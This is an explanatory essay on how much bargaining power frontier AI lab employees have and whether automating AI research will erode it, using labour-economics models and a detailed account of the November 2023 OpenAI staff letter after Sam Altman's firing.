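# The bargaining power of frontier AI company employees and how long it may last

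## Who these employees are and why their position is in question

Frontier AI companies, or labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They employ thousands of people, some of whom have skills that are hard to find elsewhere. This scarcity gives researchers and engineers an influence over their employers that office staff seldom have, and they have used it to contest the firing of a chief executive and the sale of AI to armed forces. But their work includes building AI systems that do AI research, which may end the scarcity that gives them this influence.

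### The work and the jobs

To make a frontier model, staff first collect and clean enormous quantities of text, code and images. They then train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, adjusting it until it predicts the data well, and train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Other teams test it for faults and dangerous abilities, build products on it and sell them. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced $110 billion of new investment, lists compute (computing power), distribution and capital as the three requirements for meeting demand. It does not list staff, although the company's pay bill suggests that they are hard to find.

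Research scientists devise and test ideas for better models, and research engineers turn those ideas into code that runs at full scale. The two roles overlap, and some labs call both "member of technical staff". Infrastructure engineers keep the chips, networks and power supply working. Safety researchers study whether models behave as their makers intend. Labs also employ security, product, policy and sales staff, much as other software companies do. Contractors, usually hired through outside firms, write and grade example answers for training. Headcounts usually exclude them, and most are far easier to replace.

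In early 2025, the venture capitalist Roy Bahat explained in Brookings' *Researchers United?* why these employees are scarce. Thousands of people could fill most roles at an ordinary technology company, he argued, but work at a lab is closer to science and may require doctoral-level training. That training takes years, so a lab cannot quickly recruit more of the best people. An AI technologist once told Bahat that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though this was a guess and Bahat says the number has grown since.

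Job advertisements give a rough idea of which posts stay open. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), an automated tracker, listed 749 openings at OpenAI across 33 teams in August 2026. An advertisement for a researcher in robustness and safety training had been up for 3.2 years, one for a software engineer in collective communication (the code that lets many chips exchange results) for 2.3 years, and one for an alignment researcher for two years. This is weak evidence that nobody suitable applied, because a company may leave an advertisement up permanently if it always wants more such people. Still, all ten of the oldest openings were in research, engineering, data or security.

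Pay supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent about £2.3 million on each, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). These averages cover all staff, not just researchers. The British figure also includes share awards, whose value depends on what investors think of the company as well as on how hard its staff are to replace. Stronger evidence comes from a case in Kabir, in which a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion left after one year.

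Working for a company that owns a lab does not by itself give an employee this bargaining power. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition from 4,500 Google workers asking for protection against layoffs. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) also reported that Meta was sending layoff notices to 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff. The same employer can offer enormous pay to attract one kind of worker while laying off others.

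### How many there are

The labs were small until recently. The Information reported that OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, up from 375 that February, and that Anthropic had 300, up from 85. OpenAI was about that size in November 2023, when its staff threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired.

OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). By March 2026 it had about 4,500 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year (Tetley, 2026, citing the Financial Times).

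Anthropic grew even faster. It went from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year, then deliberately slowed its hiring. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in November 2024 that "talent density beats talent mass", according to Contrary Research, which gives a count of 1,097 employees for 2025. Hiring then sped up again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gives about 5,300 employees as of September 30, 2026, so more than three-quarters of them joined after the 2025 count.

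A proposed British union at Google DeepMind would represent roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) refers to 1,200 employees in London. Both figures exclude DeepMind's staff in other countries.

All of these counts include both the people who can improve a model and the people who sell it, so the group hardest for a lab to replace is smaller than the totals, perhaps much smaller. Growth also weakens the employees' position, because several thousand people, most of them recent arrivals, will find it harder to act together than 770 colleagues did.

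### What makes a group a constituency

This small group matters to its employers because they cannot do without it. That makes it a constituency, meaning a group whose consent or cooperation those in power need and whose interests they therefore have to consider. The word more often refers to the voters of an electoral district, who fit this definition because politicians need their votes. Soldiers fit it too, because even a ruler who faces no elections needs the army's cooperation.

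Members of an interest group want the same thing and press for it but, unlike a constituency, may hold nothing that the decision-maker needs. The 4,500 Google petitioners are an interest group, and they are a constituency only to the extent that Google would suffer if they stopped cooperating. Members of a social class share an economic position, such as living from wages, whether or not anyone in power depends on them. Unemployed workers, for example, still belong to the working class. An elite is a small group with outsized wealth, standing or authority, and its members often make decisions themselves, whereas a constituency influences other people's decisions.

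A research engineer at a lab can fit all four descriptions at once by drawing a salary, owning shares worth millions, signing petitions and doing work the company needs. The engineer is part of a constituency only because the company needs that work.

Anthropic's employees also have some formal power. The company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed as part of selling shares to the public, describes a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders. The stock carries no economic rights and a vote only on "certain limited matters". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake who choose most of the board. On this reading, the founders need employees' votes as well as their labour. The need for votes could in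 principle continue after the labour had lost its value, as long as the company still had employees to cast them.

### The argument that influence follows need

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole societies. It argues that humanity could lose control of its future without machines suddenly seizing power, simply because economies, cultures and states come to need people less.

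1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People steer these institutions openly, by voting, striking or boycotting, but the dependence also exerts a quieter pressure of its own. Kulveit and colleagues trace public schooling and wider political rights in part to states that needed educated workers and motivated armies. Even autocrats, they add, need some popular acquiescence.

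2. AI reduces the need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones. AI may come to compete across nearly all cognitive work, and a company can copy an AI system in a way that it cannot copy a trained worker. Companies and governments that keep people in jobs which AI does better or more cheaply then fall behind those that do not.

3. People therefore lose influence. A strike does little harm to an employer with AI replacements to hand, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens. People might remain comfortable, even rich, and still have little say in what happens.

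Some invented figures illustrate how the second step leads to the third. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If everyone refused to work, it would lose that 80%. If taxes on AI profits later supplied 90% of its revenue, the same refusal would cost it at most 10%, and it could wait out the refusal.

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace people across most work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several such scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled early, the argument's second step would fail and people would still be needed.

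There is a different reason to doubt the third step, which is that formal rights can evidently carry influence for some time after economic need has gone. Pensioners in democracies do rather well out of public budgets because they vote, although the state has little use for their labour. But they live among working people whom the state still depends on and who expect to become pensioners themselves. No society has yet had to run on formal rights alone, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think the quieter pressure is so easy to underrate.

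Employees of frontier AI companies look like an exception to this. AI is a possible substitute for most workers, but these employees build it, and the race to build better models has raised their pay. Their employers need them to develop technology that may let other employers, and governments, stop needing everyone else. If any workforce could set conditions on how AI is introduced, it would be this one.

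The exception may not last, because the labs also want to automate AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI), and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If the plan succeeds, Anthropic's own researchers would be in the position that Kulveit and colleagues describe for everyone else.

### Two views of where their power is heading

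In the Brookings essay, Bahat calls these employees possibly "the most powerful workforce in modern history" and predicts that their power "will only grow over time" as the technology becomes more powerful. Bahat argues that losing staff could be fatal to a lab and that staff know this. But Bahat concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model. Executives control the budgets, which run to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars for one training run, and when people resign in protest, others take their place. To address these limits, Bahat proposes that employees organise, for instance through an employee representative on the board or a works council, a formal body through which staff advise management.

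In May 2026 the journalist Garrison Lovely took the opposite view in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. Lovely agrees that the researchers are irreplaceable for now, but points out that they are trying to automate their own jobs. If they succeed, "your leverage goes away first, then ours". Leverage here means the ability to obtain a concession by credibly threatening to withhold something the other side needs. Once AI can do AI research by itself, companies can replace their most expensive workers with chips. Lovely notes growing talk that this could happen in 2026 but expects it to take longer. Lovely also sees limits to employees' leverage even at its peak. They have a lot of influence over whether their company signs a contract with the Pentagon, but probably cannot get it to give up its main goal of automating human work.

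Both Bahat and Lovely have a stake in the question. Bahat invests in AI, and Lovely has written a book on how to stop the race to replace human workers. But their disagreement is real, and it depends on whether the value a lab would lose if its researchers left grows or shrinks as models improve. Suppose a lab produces 100 units of value a year and would produce only 20 without its researchers. It would lose 80 if they left. Some years later, with better models, the lab produces 1,000. If it could produce 700 without the researchers, it would lose 300, and Bahat is right that they have more power than before even though they do a smaller share of the work. If it could produce 950 without them, it would lose 50, and Lovely is right.

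Bahat's essay explains well why researchers were scarce in early 2025, but its prediction depends on their staying necessary as the models improve, and it gives no reason to expect that. Lovely identifies a mechanism that could reduce employees' bargaining power, but the claim that this power is near its peak depends on a forecast of how soon the mechanism will take effect.

Much therefore depends on facts about the labs and their employees. What could a lab still do if its researchers left, and where would they go? Why did OpenAI employees' threat to quit succeed in November 2023, when later petitions achieved less? Do shares worth millions make employees bolder, because they can afford to quit, or more reluctant to put the company's success at risk? How quickly is AI taking over AI research, and which parts of the work will people keep longest? Would the employees use any of their power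 on behalf of workers whom AI displaces? If that power is about to run out, can they use it now to win guarantees that outlast it?

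## What leverage is and what it depends on

A threat to resign gives an employee leverage only if the employer believes it and could not easily manage without that person. An indispensable researcher may still get nothing if the company knows they have no other offer and would lose valuable shares by leaving.

Influence is broader than leverage because it includes persuasion. A researcher who convinces a manager that a model needs another month of testing has changed what the company does without threatening anything. Persuasion only works if the manager is willing to listen, but employees with leverage can change a decision even when the manager still disagrees with them. Expertise gives employees leverage only if it is scarce and the lab needs it. The world's best expert on a method that a lab has abandoned has no leverage over that lab, and neither does one of a thousand equally good experts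 on a method it uses.

High pay is an unreliable sign of leverage, because employers also pay well for other reasons. One is the efficiency wage, which *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright 2000) describes as a premium that employers pay to discourage slacking when supervision is costly. A lab that pays a researcher $5 million to do what it already wanted done has conceded money but hasn't changed its plans.

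### Where workers' power comes from

Wright distinguishes two sources of workers' power. Structural power comes just from workers' place in the economy, and an individual can have it without belonging to an organisation. Associational power comes from forming collective organisations such as unions, political parties and works councils.

*Forces of Labor* (Silver, 2003), a history of workers' movements since 1870, divides structural power further, into labour-market power and workplace power. Labour-market power comes from scarce skills, low unemployment, or being able to stop work altogether and live on other income. Workplace power comes from holding a position in a tightly connected production process, where a stoppage at one point can halt work well beyond it. Railway workers have workplace power when factories rely on parts that arrive just in time.

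Lab employees have considerable structural power. Their skills are scarce, and some own enough shares that they could stop working. An engineer who keeps a training run going on tens of thousands of chips also has workplace power, because the chips sit idle if the run fails and nobody can fix it. Employees' associational power is much weaker, since they have relied mostly on open letters and petitions, which are easier to start than a union but which companies can more easily ignore.

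A new technology can reduce one kind of power while increasing another. Silver's example is Fordism, or mass production on assembly lines. It cut workers' labour-market power by making craft skills obsolete and letting employers hire people with no industrial experience. It also filled factories with newcomers whom the existing craft unions could not easily absorb, and observers at the time were certain that labour movements were finished. But a few well-placed activists could now stop a whole plant by stopping its assembly line, and a strike at a plant that made a key part could stop an entire corporation, as workers in the United States showed in the 1930s.

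Something similar could happen at the labs. AI that writes code may make coding skill less scarce while leaving a few people in charge of systems that everything else depends on. Those people would have more workplace power than before. But workers could stop Ford's assembly lines because the lines needed people to run them, and the comparison fails if AI can run the labs' systems too.

### Leaving and speaking up

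In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a failing organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). For lab employees, exit means resigning, and voice includes complaining to a manager, signing a public petition, and anything in between.

Much of the influence people have by speaking up within an organisation (voice) comes from the possibility that they will leave (exit). In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, leaders can prevent exit by choosing a policy that members will accept. Leaving causes losses, so there is a gain if everyone stays. Members with a voice in policy get a share of that gain, but they have to give something up to have that voice.

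Once people have left, they can no longer speak up inside the company. Hirschman (1994), a reprinted extract, describes this internal voice as "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members leave. If the safety researchers most likely to object to a decision all resign, their managers will hear fewer objections to the next one. A threat to leave is therefore often more useful than leaving, if the employer believes it.

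### A formula for what staff can get

A simple formula shows how these pieces fit together. Let V be the value that a lab produces with its staff. Let F be its fallback, meaning what it could still produce if they left, and let W be their outside option, meaning what they would earn elsewhere. If the two sides part, the employer has F and the staff have W. If they agree, they have V to divide between them. The gain from agreeing is therefore V − F − W. If they split that gain evenly, staff who bargain as one group receive

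W + ½(V − F − W).

Suppose V is 100, F is 10 and W is 30. The gain from agreeing is 100 − 10 − 30 = 60. Staff get their 30 plus half the gain, for a total of 60, and the employer keeps the remaining 40.

Now suppose AI tools double output to 200 while the staff remain essential. The gain rises to 160 and staff get 110. If AI can later do most of the staff's work, the employer's fallback might rise to 150. Rival labs would be automating too, so the staff's outside option might fall to 10. Staff would then get 30, half of what they had at the start, even though the lab produces twice as much.

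| Situation | V | F | W | Gain from agreeing | Staff get | Employer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| AI doubles output, staff still essential | 200 | 10 | 30 | 160 | 110 | 90 |
| AI can do most of their work | 200 | 150 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 160 |
| Rivals need fewer people too | 200 | 150 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 170 |

Leverage can thus rise before it falls. Staff gain while V grows faster than F and lose when it grows more slowly. In the example, the higher fallback lowers their pay by 70 and the poorer outside option lowers it by another 10. Their share of output starts to shrink before their pay does, falling from 60% to 55% in the second row, so record pay at a lab does not show that its employees' position is secure. If F rose to 190 with W at 10, there would be no gain left to split, and staff would get only what they could earn elsewhere.

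*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) helps explain why the two sides would split the gain evenly. It models bargainers who take turns making offers and want to settle either because delay makes them worse off or because the talks might break down. As these pressures become very small, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction that gives each side half of the gain when the two are equally placed and bargain over money. A side that can wait more comfortably than the other gets more than half.

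F and W also depend on whether the dispute is a permanent break or a delay. In a permanent break, F is what the lab could produce after the staff had gone for good. In a strike, F is what the lab earns while the strike lasts, and W is what the strikers live on. A lab can keep selling access to a model it has already trained, so a strike might do it little harm in the first weeks and much more later, as rivals release better models. Wealthy employees could afford to stay on strike until then.

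### Why acting together matters

The formula assumes that staff bargain as a group. Suppose instead that a lab's 100 employees each bargain alone. If one leaves, colleagues cover most of the work and the lab loses only 0.2, so 100 separate threats add up to 20. If all 100 leave at once, nobody remains to cover for them and the lab loses 90. Ignoring outside options, an even split gives staff a total of 10 if they bargain separately and 45 if they bargain together.

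This comparison exaggerates the difference, because each departure makes the remaining staff harder to do without. *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1993), a working paper that preceded their *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (1996), takes this into account. In its model, any employee can reopen pay talks at any time and the firm can dismiss anyone, but it cannot find trained replacements quickly. When someone quits, the firm loses that person's output and also has to pay the others more, since it now depends more on each of them. An employee who bargains alone can therefore win pay that reflects a little of the damage further departures would do. For a firm with one employee, the result is the formula above with a fallback of zero.

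Suppose the first departure from the lab of 100 costs 0.2 and the cost rises steadily to 1.6 for the last, for a total of 90. Their method then implies that staff who bargain one by one get about 33 in total. A joint threat gets them 45, which is about a third more rather than four and a half times as much.

Acting together can also leave employees with less. Stole and Zwiebel give the example of two employees who produce output worth 6 and could earn nothing elsewhere. If the firm would lose 2 from the first departure and 4 from the second, the pair get 2.67 in total when they bargain separately and 3 as a union. If the losses are reversed, they get 3.33 separately and still 3 as a union. A small team in which every member is a bottleneck resembles the second case. Thousands of lab employees with overlapping skills are closer to the first, so they have more to gain from joint action.

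People with the same skills may also get different pay. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, found an error in one theorem of Stole and Zwiebel's 1996 article, though they upheld two others. In the sequence of negotiations the article describes, people who bargain early are paid more than equally productive colleagues who bargain late. An extra dollar for the first person costs the firm less than a dollar, because the firm ends up paying less to those who bargain later. Pay is equal if anyone who turns down an offer goes to the back of the queue.

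The theory also gives employers a reason to hire more people than the work requires. In another of Stole and Zwiebel's examples, one employee produces output worth 6, two produce 7, and each could earn 2 elsewhere. With one employee, the firm pays a wage of 4 and keeps 2. With two, it pays each about 2.33 and keeps about 2.33. The second employee adds only 1 to output, less than their wage, but the firm still gains because the first employee becomes less essential and their wage falls. When labs grow from hundreds of people to thousands, they weaken each employee's position in the same way, whether or not anyone intends it.

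Stole and Zwiebel show that a firm may also choose a less productive technology to reduce its losses when employees leave. A lab could therefore benefit from automating research even where AI does the work somewhat worse than its staff, because being able to replace them lowers what they can demand.

### What the formula leaves out

Many of the things that lab employees ask for can't be divided as easily as money. A company either sells a model to an army or does not. The formula can still show how much such a demand may cost before the employer prefers to lose its staff. In the first row of the table, an agreement is worth 60 more than a separation. If staff asked for no more pay than the 30 they could earn elsewhere, the employer could accept a policy that cost it up to 60. Turning down one military contract might cost 2. Giving up the automation of AI research might cost 70, in which case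 the employer would do better to let everyone go. This fits Lovely's view that employees can affect Pentagon contracts but probably not their company's main goal.

Money can't settle some disputes. Employees who think a product is wrong may refuse to build it for any amount of money, and an executive who believes the company must build human-level AI may refuse to stop, however much the company would lose by continuing. No compromise would then satisfy both sides. The company can still weaken the employees' position by offering money to those who care less about the issue.

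Staff also agree about pay more readily than about policy. All 100 employees in the example would like a raise, but perhaps only 40 would resign over a military contract. With the same rising costs as before, 40 departures would cost the lab about 19, or about a fifth of the damage if all 100 left. A minority's share of the leverage is therefore much smaller than its share of the staff, unless it includes people in critical positions.

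The formula treats V as fixed, but it may depend on how well workers are organised. Wright argues that as workers become better organised, employers lose only up to a point, not indefinitely as is usually assumed. Beyond that point, strong worker organisations can help employers, for instance by improving training and by making workers readier to accept new technology because their jobs are safe. An employee council at a lab might similarly catch mistakes that executives had missed, and so increase the value that both sides share. Wright supports the argument about employers with a theoretical model and illustrations but doesn't test it systematically.

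### Star researchers and the companies they leave

Meta's hiring drive of 2025 shows how much people with scarce skills can obtain. According to Fortune (2025), the company wanted to catch up with OpenAI, Google and the Chinese lab DeepSeek after a tepid reception for its Llama 4 model. It reportedly offered leading researchers up to $300 million over four years and offered Ruoming Pang, an Apple executive, a $200 million package. Siegler, in *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, quotes a WIRED report that Meta made at least ten of its largest offers to OpenAI staff, with more than $100 million for the first year.

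The exact terms are disputed. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million (Nolan, 2025). Andrew Bosworth, a senior Meta executive, told employees that the figure was total pay for some new hires, not a signing bonus, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Both had an interest in the matter, since Altman was trying to keep staff and Bosworth was addressing colleagues who mostly earned far less. Altman also said the offers had failed, but before the end of June Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported that Meta had hired four OpenAI researchers: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren.

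Meta sometimes paid for a company in order to hire its people. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, to attract its head, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team. It also agreed to acquire a venture capital firm before hiring its two founders, Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman.

In the formula, Meta raised W for anyone who might receive an offer. Salaries for AI engineers rose across the industry, so people who never spoke to Meta also benefited. Nolan describes AI companies trying to keep staff with large bonuses and noncompete deals, which bar people who leave from joining a competitor for a time. A bonus makes staying more attractive, but a noncompete weakens the employee in any later dispute by making the outside option worse.

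A few enormous offers to individuals do not give a whole workforce an equally good outside option. Meta could hire ten or twenty people at $100 million a year, but not several thousand. Employees who want to threaten a mass departure need an employer willing to hire nearly all of them, as Microsoft offered to do for OpenAI's staff in November 2023.

Other employees have used their scarcity to start companies. Bahat's Brookings essay traces the practice to 1957, when the "Traitorous Eight" left Shockley Semiconductor to found Fairchild Semiconductor. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and later Safe Superintelligence. Some founders of such companies say they left specifically to build AI that reflected different values about safety. Bahat argues that the new companies also put pressure on the ones their founders left by showing that another approach can work.

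People who found a rival company have far more say over what they build than most employees ever get. But they also leave the company whose conduct they objected to, and Hirschman's argument implies that those who remain there have a weaker voice. The new company must also compete, for staff as well as in research. Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Gross, to Meta. Anthropic's founding added a strong competitor to the AI race, and competition is why Anthropic, too, is trying to automate AI research.

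A star who stays an employee usually has more power over their own salary than over what the company builds. Suppose a lab would lose 5% of its value if one researcher left. The lab would pay up to that amount to keep them, which is a huge salary for an individual. But if the researcher demanded that the lab drop a product worth 20% of its value, the lab would let them go. Meta's recruits were in a similar position, since Meta paid them to join its superintelligence group and do work it already wanted done. Some recruits also gained influence by leading teams, but a company can withdraw the authority it grants. If the lab would lose 90% of its value when a hundred colleagues left together, they could make it drop the product, as long as they all cared enough to leave over it and the lab believed they would.

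## The November 2023 letter at OpenAI

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff made demands of the board that had just fired Sam Altman and threatened to leave together. Within two days they had most of what they had asked for. Altman, the company's investors and its main partner, Microsoft, wanted much the same thing, so it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to the employees.

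Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, later brought against the company, Altman and Microsoft, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. A jury rejected the claims in May 2026 because Musk had brought them too late, but the case had already revealed sworn testimony and private messages from most of the people involved. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, notes that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

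### A board with the power to fire

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to attract investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which retells Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), explains that the mission of benefiting humanity was supposed to come before investors' returns. Microsoft had pledged up to $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The only employees on the board were executives.

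The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director in writing and without warning. After three departures in 2023, six directors remained, so four votes were enough. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora.

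Sutskever supplied the fourth vote to remove Altman. He testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not "obviously friendly with Sam". He sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the directors acted on a pattern of behavior, including resistance to their oversight, rather than on any single cause.

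OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive without the consent of those who opposed the decision, but it could not make employees work for his successor.

### From the firing to the letter

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday, November 16, and told Murati that night that she would be interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon on Friday. In their public statement, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman, whom they had removed from the board, quit within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

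The reaction surprised Sutskever. The journalist Keach Hagey, who wrote a 2025 book about Altman, reported that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer. He denied this under oath, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He also called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

OpenAI's executives were the first to turn against the board. According to the newsletter article *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and others told the directors at one meeting that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. Sutskever testified that at another meeting the executives said OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

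The directors looked for another way to keep the company going, and on Saturday or Sunday they discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, did not know which side had proposed it. He recalled that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and that the talks ended very quickly.

Microsoft was preparing its own alternative, and by Saturday evening its lawyers had the papers for a new subsidiary ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. On Sunday Murati told a director that she planned to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft.

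### What the letter demanded and what staff got

The employees' letter became public on Monday morning. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the letter's complaints that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations and had replaced Murati against the company's interests. According to the letter, OpenAI's leadership team had already suggested that the board resign.

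Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) quotes the letter, in which the signers said they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. Microsoft had assured them that it had positions there for every OpenAI employee. They said they would leave "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. Taylor had been a senior executive at Salesforce, and Hurd was a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year.

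The letter said that signers "may choose to resign", which committed them to nothing, but it also made a conditional threat: "we will take this step imminently". An employee could sign to put pressure on the board and still decide later to stay. The letter was therefore good evidence of what employees wanted, but weaker evidence that they would resign.

About 500 people signed the letter at first. The number passed 700 by Monday afternoon and reached 747 of roughly 770 employees by the end of the day, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, while he was still a member of the board whose resignation the signatories demanded, and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

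The directors still held out. A person with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that the directors were prepared to test whether employees would really quit. The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday, so the threat was never tested.

| The letter's demand | The settlement |
|---|---|
| All directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the other seat |
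| Altman returns | He became chief executive again, without his board seat |
| Brockman returns | He rejoined the company, without his board seat |
| No demand for an inquiry | Altman accepted an investigation into the events |

The staff got the change they cared about most. The outgoing directors kept one of their own on the board and obtained an investigation, so they still had some bargaining power. Altman also wanted the dispute to end. He told Microsoft's executives that the arrangement was "bullshit" but that he wanted to save the company. He regained most of what he gave up within four months. In March 2024 the investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

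Microsoft had more say over the new board than the people who signed the letter. Altman sent names to Nadella and Scott, who approved some and rejected others. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports from the trial that they discussed 14 candidates and vetoed at least two. Nadella testified that he had objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire's trial report. He said his comments were suggestions that the board could have ignored. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, joined the board the following year.

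The employees used their leverage to return authority to Altman and pass oversight to a new board. They had not asked for a seat on that board or for any right to a say in later decisions.

### What the crisis put at risk for staff

Many employees were about to become much richer. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were planning a tender offer, in which employees could sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Thrive had not yet sent the money when the board fired Altman, and the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that the sale could fall through if he did not return.

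Private trading in OpenAI's shares also stopped after the firing, leaving deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars pending. A week earlier, sellers had offered blocks of shares at prices that valued the company above $100 billion. Some investors considered writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to push the directors out. A write-down would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money.

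Messages from the lawsuit indicate roughly what the staff's claims were worth. While Microsoft was discussing whether to take in the team, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, texted that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares (Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). The $25 billion averages about $32 million for each of 770 employees, although the holdings were surely very unequal. The sale went ahead after Altman's return.

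### Why nearly everyone signed

Protecting these shares is an obvious motive, even for employees who did not admire Altman, because his return would rescue the tender offer. But about half the staff had joined since February 2023, and nearly all of them signed, though most probably had few shares ready to sell. They may have been thinking of what their shares would be worth later, or they may have had other reasons.

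Sutskever had more money at stake than almost anyone, with vested shares worth about $4 billion. He testified that he "was not concerned" about losing his equity that weekend. He said he had changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed", and at trial he said he had put his life into the company. His testimony is limited evidence, because he gave it two years later, when he still owned a large stake and believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But he had voted to fire Altman with the same shares at stake, so money alone does not explain what he did.

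Murati's case shows that people could sign the letter without being loyal to Altman. She had complained about his management for more than a year and given Sutskever much of his evidence against Altman. Yet she wanted Altman to stay, and she distrusted the way the directors had acted. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports her testimony that without him OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Others probably signed for similar reasons, because they wanted to keep their colleagues and finish their work, whatever they thought of Altman.

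Employees feared that OpenAI would collapse, and by signing the letter they partly created that danger. The company still had its chips, models and customers on Friday. Some customers were looking at rivals by Monday, but the main threat was staff leaving, and each new signature made that more likely. An engineer who agreed with the board might have stayed if a tenth of the staff were leaving, but signed if nine-tenths were, because there might be no company left to stay at. The first 500 signatures are therefore better evidence of what employees wanted than the last 240.

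Employees also faced social pressure. Hundreds posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people" or hearts in support of Altman, and colleagues could see who had joined in. Staff pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change his position, according to the Financial Times report. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

The letter came partly from senior management. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes messages in which Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the letter to the board. She answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". When she later told Scott that Sutskever had signed, she called the letter "our petition". Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize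 that she was the wind". For an ordinary employee, signing meant agreeing with almost every senior manager, and refusing was probably riskier.

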